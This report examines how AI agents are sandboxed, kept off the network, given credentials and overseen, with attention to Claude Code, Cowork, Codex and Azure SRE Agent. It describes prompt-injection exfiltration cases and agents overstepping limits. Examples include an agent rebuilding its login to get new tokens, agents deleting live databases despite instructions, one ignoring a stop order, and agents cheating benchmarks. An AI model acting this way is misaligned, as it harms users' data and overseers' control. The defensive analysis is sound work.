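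Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Other developers may see a smaller reduction, because Anthropic's staff know the product unusually well and other developers' tools may need more exceptions. The figure also doesn't measure whether accidents fell. Still, a large reduction in prompts is plausible, because many routine commands only need access to the project folder. To be effective, the sandbox has to restrict both files and network traffic. Without network limits, an agent could send out any secrets it can read, and without file limits it could alter system files to regain network access.

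Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and the programs they start, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Sandboxing*. Claude's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, and when Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop. By default, shell commands can read almost the entire computer. Some common developer tools, including Docker, do not work inside the sandbox. When a command fails there, Claude can ask to run it outside. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without it, unless someone has changed that setting. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a similar arrangement for Codex, which also edits freely within a workspace and asks before going beyond it.

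A sandbox also doesn't help against code that runs before the sandbox is in place. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, an attacker put a command in a project's settings file. Claude Code read the file during start-up and ran the command before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing a project's settings.

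Claude Cowork does general office work, so Anthropic could not assume that its users understood shell commands such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in a folder and its subfolders. Anthropic therefore ran the first version of Cowork in a full virtual machine, so that the boundary did not depend on the user's judgement. The only parts of the user's disk visible inside the virtual machine were the folder the user had chosen and a folder of Claude's own settings.

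In that first version, the harness ran inside the virtual machine along with the code it executed, so no outside process could exempt a command from the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether to sandbox each command. A cleverly worded injection or a tired user can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

### What the virtual machine broke

Cowork's harness originally ran inside the virtual machine, so whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Claude could not respond to the user and the whole product was unusable. Anthropic moved the harness to the user's computer and left only code execution inside the virtual machine, much as UK AISI does in its tests. Claude can now respond and help find the fault when the virtual machine crashes. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still restricts which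 files and network connections the code can access. But a fault in the harness could now do more damage because the harness is no longer isolated.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. These are programs on the user's computer that connect Claude to other software through MCP. Inside the virtual machine, they were harder to audit and could break when it updated, and some could not work because they needed a database or another program on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets company administrators decide which ones to allow. The virtual machine therefore does not limit what these servers do, just as the Codex sandbox does not limit MCP tools.

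Isolation also made Cowork harder for corporate customers to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers to detect signs of an attack in running programs. Their security teams asked Anthropic why this software could not monitor activity inside Cowork. It could not because the virtual machine appears to the host as one opaque process. Anthropic's workaround lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which the company acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring.

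Some monitoring still works from outside the sandbox, such as the network monitoring that exposed UK AISI's agents in July. But an agent can destroy files in a shared folder without generating unusual network traffic. A company that adopts Cowork therefore gains protection for the rest of the computer but loses some of its ability to notice trouble in the folder where Claude is working.

### When the sandbox holds and the files are lost

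In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). He recovered the files only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions out of Claude's reach (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). If Claude had permission to change the folder, even a flawless virtual machine would have allowed the deletion. Prasakis accepts this risk in SideKernel, a microVM for coding agents, noting that the agent "may read, edit or destroy anything in the mounted directory".

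Such losses make up a large share of the known harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including 207 with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42% of those 207 cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, and a well-configured sandbox could have prevented much of it. In the rest, the agent damaged or leaked files within the project, which it usually needs to be able to change. These figures suggest that confining an agent to its project would leave more than half of the reported cases unaddressed. They do not show how often agents fail, because people are more likely to publish disasters than minor mistakes.

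Narrower permissions within the folder can help. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Read-only access suits an agent that summarises documents, but not one that has to edit them. The no-delete option would probably have saved Baude's files, but deletion accounted for only 39% of the cases Zhong and colleagues analysed. Another 44% involved writing, which the no-delete option still allows. In some of those cases, an agent replaced working code with placeholders or emptied a file.

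A permitted folder can also contain links to files elsewhere, which the user may not realize. Anthropic therefore warns developers to follow such links before checking whether access is allowed. Cross describes a case from September 2026 in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. Cross attributes the mistake to a directory junction, a Windows link that makes a folder from elsewhere on the disk appear inside another.

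A backup limits the damage only if the agent cannot reach it. Many programmers rely on Git, which records successive versions of a project. But Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete, and it does not track files outside the project or files the user has set it to ignore. In the reports with information on whether recovery was possible, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent.

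Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that stores an agent's changes in a separate area and leaves the original files alone until the user accepts the changes. It also takes a snapshot after every command, so the agent can see what the command did and go back if necessary. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject it at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with ordinary files, about 99% of the time, and interrupted the user less.

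The user still has to examine the changes before accepting them, and a careless review could miss a ruined document. Some actions, such as reading a password, cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks before allowing access to sensitive files. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock can also hold back file changes and discard them later, but it cannot do the same for network traffic. Restoring the files on the user's computer does not recall an email the agent has sent or reverse a change it has made to a record on another company's server.

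## Isolating the agent from the internet

A company has to limit egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox, to stop an agent from sending out data or acting on outside systems. Some limits also keep out web pages where an attacker could plant instructions. But many jobs need something from the internet, even if it's only a piece of software, so vendors offer several settings between no internet access and unrestricted access.

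### Degrees of isolation

| Setting | What the agent can reach | Work it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | Nothing outside the sandbox | Edit and test code with the software already installed; work on documents the user supplies |
| Local copies of packages | Software that someone downloaded in advance | Also build projects that need those packages |
| Cached search | Stored copies of web content | Also look up documentation and background facts, but not live prices or pages behind a login |
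| Proxy with an allowlist | Listed sites only | Install new packages and use chosen online services |
| Approval for each unfamiliar site | Listed sites, plus any that a person approves | Almost any task, while someone is there to answer |
| Open access | Any public site | Open-ended research, shopping and bookings |

Even the strictest setting usually leaves some connections open, because the model runs on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a level called None for the cloud version of Claude Code. At this level, the harness can still contact Anthropic, and any MCP connectors the user has turned on still work because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. The agent can therefore still send email if the user leaves an email connector on.

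Programming usually requires packages, ready-made pieces of software that a project builds on. People can download in advance only the packages they expect the agent to need, and Sivaraman and colleagues found that agents often need others once they have started.

Cached search gives an agent information from the web without live access to it. Codex uses it by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains. Because the agent never visits the indexed sites, its searches cannot leak data to their owners. But an indexed page may contain planted instructions, so OpenAI tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

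An allowlist specifies the only destinations an agent may contact, and a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) enforces it. Claude Code's proxy runs outside the sandbox, where the agent's code cannot easily alter it. When a command tries to reach an unlisted site, the user can refuse, allow it once or allow it permanently. These approvals keep most tasks possible, but nobody is available to give them when an agent works overnight.

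Vendors of coding agents have chosen different defaults for internet access. The cloud version of Codex starts its agent offline, while the cloud version of Claude Code lets its agent reach a list of package libraries and other development sites. Kiro's *Internet Access* describes three levels of access for its coding agent and recommends the strictest for tasks that need no outside software. That level still lets the agent copy projects from GitHub and submit changes to them.

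### Codex in the cloud and inside OpenAI

In the cloud version of Codex, the customer supplies a project and a set-up script that installs the packages the project needs. Codex first runs the script in a container with full internet access. It then deletes any passwords and keys the script used and hands control to the agent, whose commands have no internet connection by default. The agent edits the code, tests it with the installed packages and returns its changes for review.

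The connection is therefore open only while a fixed script is running, before the model has read anything that could redirect it. However, installing a package often runs a stranger's code. A malicious package could steal the keys during set-up without involving the agent. It could also affect colleagues, since OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that business customers share saved copies of a prepared environment.

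A customer can turn on internet access for the agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the customer can allow only the domains they list, a preset list of 71 domains for common development software, or all domains. The customer can also restrict the agent to request types meant for reading, which blocks ordinary uploads.

OpenAI illustrates the danger with a user who asks Codex to fix a bug described on a public GitHub page. The description includes a command that is presented as a way to reproduce the bug but sends the project's latest commit message, a note about the last change, to an outside server. The command fails if the agent has no internet connection or can reach only the sites on the preset list, which does not include that server.

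*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company limits internet access when its own staff use Codex. Web search uses only cached content. A proxy lets commands reach expected destinations, blocks some sites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The published settings allow Microsoft's login service and OpenAI's own domains, and block Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. An automated reviewer can grant some approvals, so routine work doesn't have to wait for a person.

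Unfamiliar sites already need approval, but blocking Pastebin outright keeps the agent off it even if the person or program reviewing the request would have approved it by mistake. Administrators enforce these requirements, and individual users cannot override them. OpenAI logs how often the network limits block a request or require approval, but it did not publish the counts with the policy.

### When a harmful request looks authorised

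In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an employee pasted a prompt into Claude Code from an email that looked like a colleague asking for help. Claude Code leaked cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic believes a human contractor with the same instructions would also have complied. The result shows why a company might want a limit that no one can talk the agent out of.

The 25 runs all used the same prompt, so they show how reliably that prompt worked, not how often such attacks succeed in general.

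A network allowlist blocks uploads to unlisted destinations even when the request looks authorised, whether it came from the user, an attacker or the model's own misunderstanding. Requiring approval for each new site would have protected less well in this case, because the request would have gone to the employee who already believed the task was routine.

The prompt then became a risk to other agents, because Anthropic's staff shared it on the company's internal Slack, which some of its agents read. After someone pointed this out, Anthropic added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A company cannot easily keep every harmful instruction away from its agents, so it helps to limit where they can send data.

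*Silent Egress* (2026) tested attacks that hide instructions in web content. A domain allowlist stopped every attempted leak, while a combination of prompt-based defences let more than half of the attacks succeed. The allowlist's success is unsurprising, since the attacker's address was not on it. Attackers who can receive data at an allowed address are harder to stop.

### What an allowed address permits

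Someone outside Anthropic found that an attacker could steal a user's files from Claude Cowork through an address on its allowlist. The allowlist had to include Anthropic's own API because Cowork cannot work without it, but the API also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

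Removing the address from the list would have disabled Cowork. Anthropic instead had a proxy inside the virtual machine accept only requests carrying the key issued to that session. Claude can still use Anthropic's interface, but the proxy rejects an attacker's key. The check had to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers could not tell Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

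Anthropic now thinks of an entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant". Permitting an address gives the agent every function it can reach there, including ones that the person who added the address never considered. Anthropic could make the repair because it ran the service and knew which key was legitimate. A company that allows its agent to use someone else's file-sharing service has the same problem and may have no such check. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox does not inspect the content of traffic by default, and Anthropic leaves it to users to allow only domains they trust.

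GitHub is hard to restrict because coding agents need it to download software, but anyone with an account can publish there. Agents in UK AISI's July test used it to leave messages for one another. Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing the whole site also permits content its users post. Even so, Docker's standard preset includes code-hosting sites, and OpenAI's list of common domains includes GitHub.

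More precise rules can permit some functions of a site without the rest. One example is Codex's restriction to requests that only read data, although an agent could still leak a short secret by putting it in the address of a page it requests. GitHub lets customers of its Copilot coding agent allow a single folder on a server. Anthropic sends Claude Code's cloud traffic to GitHub through a separate proxy, which lets the agent upload changes only to the branch (the separate line of changes) it is working on. OpenAI's internal policy permits a specific command for viewing proposed changes on GitHub. Such rules are safer than permitting a whole domain, but someone has to know what each service can do and write a rule for it.

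Attackers may also be able to disguise a destination. In domain fronting, a request appears to be for an allowed site but goes to a different one on the same hosting network. In DNS rebinding, an attacker changes a domain name's IP address after the proxy has checked it, so the name leads to a machine inside the company. Codex checks for rebinding, but OpenAI says the check reduces the risk without eliminating it. It advises customers who expect such attacks to add controls at a lower level of the network.

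Traffic that never passes through the proxy is a simpler problem. Copilot's firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or set-up steps, and GitHub warns that a sophisticated attack may bypass it. Pirch and colleagues found that only some of the open-source agents they examined filtered network traffic. They recommend applying the same controls to browsing, email, messaging and shell commands, since an agent can leak a document through any of them.

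### The loss in completed work

No published experiment appears to have run the same commercial tasks with open internet access and with none while keeping everything else fixed. The closest experiments restrict part of the connection or change other conditions too. They suggest that coding agents lose relatively little when they can still get most of their packages, though working around a blocked site can take a lot of resources.

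*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy modelled on company security rules. The policy combined an allowlist of 205 domains with read-only system folders and reduced privileges. Depending on the agent, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and the average cost of a task rose by 16 to 167%.

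The allowlist probably caused only a small part of the drop in success. The full policy made seven tasks impossible, but only one because of the network restrictions alone. That task needed a file from Hugging Face, which was not on the list. On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when agents lost only their administrator rights, and to 65.1% when Davidovich and colleagues added the allowlist, the file restrictions and further limits on privileges. These additions together lowered the rate by less than two points, but the allowlist's own share is unknown because nobody tested it separately.

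Blocked sites caused a lot of extra work. Runs that reached the network limit were refused 10.5 times on average. In one statistics task, the main R package library was not on the list of allowed sites, and 31 of 36 runs tried to use it. The agents then tried other sources until they found an allowed one that had the package. Nobody had explained the policy to them and they saw only error messages, so telling an agent in advance which sites it can use might avoid some of this work.

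Access to web search makes a modest difference to programming. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 coding tasks with and without tools for searching and reading the web. Seven models did better with the tools, mostly by about two percentage points, and tasks in specialised scientific fields benefited most. But when the results are split by model and type of task, models did worse with the tools in ten of the 32 comparisons. In some of the failures, the agent relied on irrelevant results or advice for the wrong version of a package. Newer models may make better use of search. The test environments also had the necessary packages installed, so the result is weak evidence about agents that have to build a project without them.

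Coding tests can overstate the value of internet access when the answer is online. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked models to rebuild existing programs and, in one version, gave them unrestricted internet access but forbade cheating. Automated judges flagged cheating by the three stronger models on 20 to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are uncertain. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by blocking pages that would reveal the solutions, which makes the small gains they found more credible.

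For everyday tasks such as choosing products and planning trips, web search alone may give an agent much of the benefit of full internet access. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared settings for one Codex agent on 25 tasks. The agent scored 77.4% with web search but no network access for its commands, and 79.0% with full network access. Cutting the time allowed for each step from 50 minutes to 15 had a larger effect, lowering the fully connected agent's score to 73.5%. The comparison of network settings is rough, because the setting without network access also ran on a different kind of machine, and a gap of 1.6 points on 25 tasks could easily be chance. *EverydayBench* did not test the agent without search, but it would probably have done much worse on tasks that require current information.

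Some jobs require a live connection. An agent can compare flights using stored pages, but it has to contact the airline to book one. Anthropic could suspend live internet access in its internal tests, and AISI could require a reason for it, because testers can often use a simulated site instead. A simulated site doesn't work for a customer who wants a real ticket.

### Keeping an allowlist current

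OpenAI says finding the right domains may take "some trial and error", and provides its preset list to reduce the work. A long list can still miss many of the sites a project needs. Davidovich and colleagues used 89 tasks, and the reference solutions for 36 of them required downloads from a total of 30 domains. Their 205-domain list, adapted from the default for Claude Code's cloud version, contained only nine of these domains. The list had an equivalent source for nearly all the missing sites, but the agent had to find it.

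Administrators can correct the list only if they know what it blocked. Copilot posts a warning alongside the agent's proposed changes, giving the blocked address and the command that requested it. Docker keeps a log of blocked requests. Without such a record, a wrongly blocked request can look like an ordinary fault. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, people describe connections that failed even though they had turned access on. One user suggests that the program needed a setting to send its traffic through the proxy. If so, adding domains to the list would not have helped.

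Larger organisations also have to decide where to keep the list. GitHub lets an organisation set rules for all its projects, and by default each project's administrators can add more. Anthropic lets administrators create shared environments for Claude Code's cloud version, but administrators cannot add a domain to every member's environments at once. If staff have set up their own environments, the company may have to make the same correction in each one.

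The easiest way to stop errors from blocked connections is to allow more addresses than the agent needs. In Codex, a single `*` rule permits every public address that no other rule blocks. OpenAI advises customers to use narrower rules where they can, but someone then has to update those rules whenever a supplier moves its downloads or a project starts using a package from a new source.

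## Credentials and permissions

Many customers want an agent to change something outside its sandbox, such as a server's settings, an account record or a payment. The agent then needs permitted access outside the sandbox, and usually a credential such as a password, key or token. Neither the sandbox nor an ordinary allowlist limits what the agent does with that access.

Microsoft ran into this problem with Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in systems that customers run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta, 2026), by a Microsoft engineering manager, describes four failures, none involving an attacker, that led the company to redesign the agent.

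### Four failures at Microsoft

In an early test, the agent was preparing a code change for GitHub when its short-lived access token expired. The harness should have supplied a new one. Because the harness ran on the same machine as the agent's code, the agent was able to read its source and rebuild the login procedure. The agent then asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk, including one for obtaining further tokens. Microsoft has since moved the agent's code and tools into a microVM and kept the harness and everything that issues credentials outside it.

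The second failure began with a screenshot in an alert. The agent had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service it found on the public internet. The prompt had told the agent not to do this, but the network allowed it. The screenshot was a test image, but a customer's data could have left by the same route. Microsoft now blocks outgoing connections by default, at a point the agent cannot alter. Customers may not have this protection, because Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)*, as it stood in June 2026, listed unrestricted internet access as the default. Mehta was writing in August and may be describing a later version.

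The agent also once found a password that a customer had left in a code repository. It quoted the password in its findings and saved it to its memory, with a note never to use it. The note was sensible, but the password was now stored in two more places where nobody would think to look for it. Microsoft's remedy is a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model sees them. In August the filter was still being piloted internally, and it can remove only the secrets it recognises.

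In the fourth case, the agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines after completing five safety checks. The logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent recalled an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. It had a valid credential and a permitted network path, and it used a route that the approval policy did not cover, so better isolation would not have helped. Microsoft responded by requiring a person to approve changes, and it is now building a separate check on the evidence behind each action.

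### Using a credential without holding it

Any code in a sandbox may be able to read the credentials stored there. Microsoft's rule is that the sandbox can use credentials but cannot possess them. When the agent uploads a change to GitHub, the process works roughly like this:

1. The upload program, `git`, asks for a login in its usual way and receives a placeholder, a string that is worthless anywhere else.
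2. `git` sends its request with the placeholder where the credential would normally go.
3. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that the placeholder belongs to the tool call now running, that the request is going to the right project and that it asks only for the approved operation. A placeholder for uploading one branch does not work for changing the project's settings.
4. If the request passes, the proxy swaps in a real, short-lived credential and forwards it.
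5. The placeholder expires after that one request, so a copy of it is useless.

An expired token no longer gives the agent a reason to obtain its own, because renewal happens outside the sandbox. The network rules still matter because GitHub's login procedure is public. A capable model could implement it without reading any source code, and only the proxy would keep the model from reaching the login page.

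Docker's sandboxes use a simpler version. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, a proxy on the developer's computer replaces the placeholder with the real credential when a request goes to a listed domain. The proxy matches the request to a service but does not limit the credential to one operation. The agent can't steal the developer's GitHub token, but it can do anything the token allows. Keys for SSH, a common way to log in to servers, work similarly. Code in the sandbox can request a signature that proves the developer's identity, but it cannot copy the key.

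The method takes some work to set up because most web traffic is encrypted. The proxy has to decrypt each request, change it and encrypt it again, and the programs in the sandbox have to trust the proxy's certificate. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that this complicates certificate management and that some programs ignore proxy settings altogether. It suggests an alternative, a custom tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request itself.

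Some logins never send the password, so the proxy has nothing to replace. For example, a program can log in to PostgreSQL, a widely used database, by proving that it knows the password. *sproxy (secure proxy)* addresses this by opening the real database connection itself and giving the agent a temporary token for a local connection.

A server's reply can also contain secrets. An error message might repeat the credential, or an administrative command might be designed to return a key. Docker masks some returned secrets but says it cannot guarantee that they stay hidden. Microsoft overstates its protection when it claims in its documentation that its design makes credential theft "structurally impossible", because the filter for returned secrets is unfinished and the surrounding software can have faults. In April 2026 Microsoft published *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability*,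 a record of a flaw in the agent's gateway.

### Reads, changes and deletions

A placeholder protects the credential from theft, but the proxy still needs a rule for which operations to approve. Microsoft sorts operations by consequence. Under the current rule, as Mehta describes it, an agent can read freely, needs a person's approval to make changes, and cannot delete anything. Reading can still expose a secret, as the third failure showed, but it does not break a running system.

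Customers can set looser rules, and some of the defaults are looser. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to Azure and waits for approval. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Microsoft's documentation from June 2026 recommends Review mode for production incidents (faults in live systems), but incident response plans use Autonomous mode by default. It suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then automating the kinds that people consistently approve.

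Administrators can also write rules for particular commands. For example, the pattern `bash(az * delete *)` blocks deletions through Azure's command-line program. According to Microsoft, such a pattern does not cover Python scripts, which need their own rule. Mehta reports that Microsoft recently closed a similar gap that let the agent reach a blocked action through another tool. An "ask" rule has no effect in Autonomous mode, where the system approves the request automatically.

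A limit on an agent's account is harder to get around than a limit on its tools. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* says that each agent has its own account, which the customer can set up with mostly read-only access or with permission to make changes. If the account cannot delete a database, Azure refuses the deletion whichever tool the agent uses. The read-only level still allows at least one change, which is closing monitoring alerts.

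### The same restart on two machines

Suppose an agent tries to restart an application that is running slowly because it has used up its memory. On a staging system, a copy used to test changes, the restart takes perhaps a minute and no customer notices. On the database server behind a busy shop, the same command would cut off every open connection, and payments in progress might fail.

A rule based only on the command treats these cases the same. Requiring approval for every change protects the shop, but it also means waking an engineer at night to restart a test system. Blocking restarts would be worse, because a restart is sometimes the correct repair. In Microsoft's demonstration, for example, restarting a PostgreSQL server clears the old connections that have clogged it.

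Mehta therefore wants a guard outside the agent's reasoning to score the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The staging restart would go ahead if current readings confirmed the memory problem. The database restart would go to a person because of what depends on that server. If the monitoring service were down, even the staging restart should wait, since the agent would be guessing. The same test would have caught the agent's shutdown of the virtual machine, which it carried out with two checks missing.

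This is a better rule than approving commands by name, but Microsoft is still building the guard, and Mehta calls it the least settled part of the design. There are no published error rates. The guard also depends on an accurate record of what each machine does. If someone has labelled the shop's database a test system, the guard will treat it as one, and outdated labels are common in large companies.

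### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent that serves a whole team can also let people take actions they are not allowed to take themselves. For example, a junior engineer who is not allowed to restart the payment system could ask the agent to do it if the agent has permission. Security engineers call a program that can be used this way a confused deputy. Preventing this requires that the agent have no more authority in a given task than the person who requested it.

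Microsoft describes three user roles for its Azure SRE Agent. Readers can view the agent's work, Standard Users can also ask it to do things, and only Administrators can approve its actions. If a Standard User asks it to fix a faulty setting, the agent drafts a plan and waits for an Administrator to approve it. After approval, the agent carries out the plan using its own account.

Shared memory is a less obvious way around such roles. A junior engineer might tell the agent that a certain server is always safe to shut down. If the agent stores this, it could act on it weeks later while working for an Administrator. Mehta proposes using the person's role to determine, before the agent starts reasoning, which tools it has, which memories it can read or write and which credentials the proxy will supply. The agent may never widen the person's authority, though the environment may narrow it.

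The documented product does not seem to follow this rule everywhere. Any user can add a rule to a single conversation that lets a tool run without approval. The conversation rule overrides an administrator's "ask" rule, but not a ban. As documented, this lets Standard Users waive an approval they have no power to give, unless another check stops them.

When the agent's account lacks a permission, an Administrator can let it use their own for one task. During what Microsoft calls a deep investigation, the agent uses that permission for every operation in the task, so a single click may authorize actions the Administrator has not seen yet.

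### Three deleted databases

Agents with valid access have destroyed several companies' live data.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs applications. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nothing in the system blocked the command. A separate development database would have limited the loss to test data, and Replit introduced that separation afterwards. The separation is incomplete because, when a user publishes an application, Replit applies the agent's changes to the development database's structure to the live database as well. A column the agent deletes in development can therefore still disappear from the live database.

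*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (Grigorev, 2026) describes how Claude Code deleted an online course platform, including 2.5 years of students' work, in February 2026. Alexey Grigorev runs the platform on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and manages its servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes infrastructure according to a stored record of what exists. He had moved to a new laptop but left the record on the old one, so Terraform began building everything again. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude Code to remove the duplicates. He then copied over the old record so that the agent could compare the two sets. Claude loaded that record into Terraform and ran `terraform destroy`, which deleted the real platform.

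An approval prompt might not have saved the live database. The agent announced the command beforehand, and Grigorev let it run because he thought it would delete only the duplicates. A list of the actual targets would have given him a better chance of noticing the mistake, and an account without permission to delete the database would have stopped the command whatever he believed. Keeping the new project in separate infrastructure, as Claude had recommended, would also have helped, but Grigorev wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

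In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, from the hosting service Railway. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. According to Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and judged that a deletion would help. It found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a single deletion request, which Railway carried out at once.

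If the disk had held a placeholder instead of the token, it would have contained nothing useful to find. A narrower token would also have helped, because this one covered the customer's entire account. The Daily WTF points out that Railway's tokens could be limited to a project or environment, but not to particular operations. A token for changing web addresses in the live environment could therefore also delete its data. PocketOS could still have protected the live database by using a token limited to a test environment.

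### What backups and undo can repair

All three owners got their data back, two of them with help from their hosting company. Lemkin recovered his with Replit's rollback function, which the agent had told him would not work. Agents can be wrong about what is recoverable, so it is worth trying to recover data even when an agent says it is lost.

The other two also appeared to have lost their backups. The command that deleted Grigorev's database also deleted its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The faster support added about 10% to his bill. At Railway, deleting the database also made its backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway recovered the data, and it keeps separate copies at another site for disaster recovery.

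Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night an automatic job restores the latest one into a new database and runs a simple query to check that it works. He has turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. Someone with enough access could still switch it off, but a single mistaken command no longer deletes everything. He also runs every destructive command himself, which is less convenient than leaving it to an agent.

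Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that storage deleted by a program's request would be kept for 48 hours before being erased. Railway already did this for deletions made through its website, but requests from programs had taken effect immediately. The delay is a simple protection that works even if the agent misbehaves and the customer has configured nothing. However, someone must notice the deletion within two days, which is likely when a whole database vanishes and much less likely when an agent deletes one old archive.

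A delay on deleting storage doesn't help with wrong changes to the data inside it, but a company can undo these by restoring the database to an earlier point. According to *Data recovery*, Replit's Core plan keeps seven days of history for live databases. But if an agent corrupts prices at 10 a.m. and someone notices at noon, restoring the whole database also removes two hours of genuine orders, which staff then have to re-enter or merge from another copy.

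Sometimes the data an agent deletes cannot be recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and erased months of work, leaving the series unable to air. Even when data is fully recovered, the service will still have been down for a time.

Reversibility is a useful test of which actions need approval, and Mehta would keep human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences. Azure SRE Agent's Review mode does not yet use this test. It requires approval to restart an application, which may cause less than a minute of downtime, but by default it can send an email without approval.

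## Human monitoring

A company that promises human monitoring of its agents could mean that a person approves each action before it runs, watches the agent live with the power to stop it, reviews its logs afterwards, or is on call to answer alerts. Only the first guarantees that a person can refuse an action before it takes effect.

### Prevention and discovery

Suppose an online shop's agent misreads a new returns policy and starts refunding orders that do not qualify. The earlier a person reviews the agent's actions, the more of these refunds they can prevent.

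| Practice | What it can prevent | What it can only discover |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each refund beforehand | Every wrong refund, including the first, if the person recognises it | Mistakes that the request did not reveal |
| Watching live with power to stop | Wrong refunds after the person notices the mistake | Refunds that went out before then |
| Reviewing logs afterwards | The same mistake on later days | All of that day's wrong refunds |
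| Being on call for alerts | Wrong refunds after an alert | Refunds that went out before the alert, and nothing at all if no alert comes |

Live monitoring suits harm that builds up over minutes or hours, but does little against a single command that deletes a database before anyone can react. The person watching must also be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a more dependable design from Alibaba's cloud business, a sandbox in which a person can take over the agent's session at any moment.

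Reviewing logs does not delay the agent, but even a complete log can fail to reveal an attack. Anthropic points out that when planted instructions lead an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. On-call staff depend on something else to alert them, and in UK AISI's July test the alert took three days.

Developers tend to combine these practices and to begin oversight before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Besides watching the agent and reviewing its output, the developers set limits in advance and worked out a plan with it. They wanted oversight to be efficient and accepted that it would not be perfect. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct,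 which avoids the need to read the code but misses errors the tests do not cover.

### One dangerous command among many

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and small-team users of Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier reviews each tool call in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment the company ran beforehand to compare the classifier with people.

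Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran in either case.

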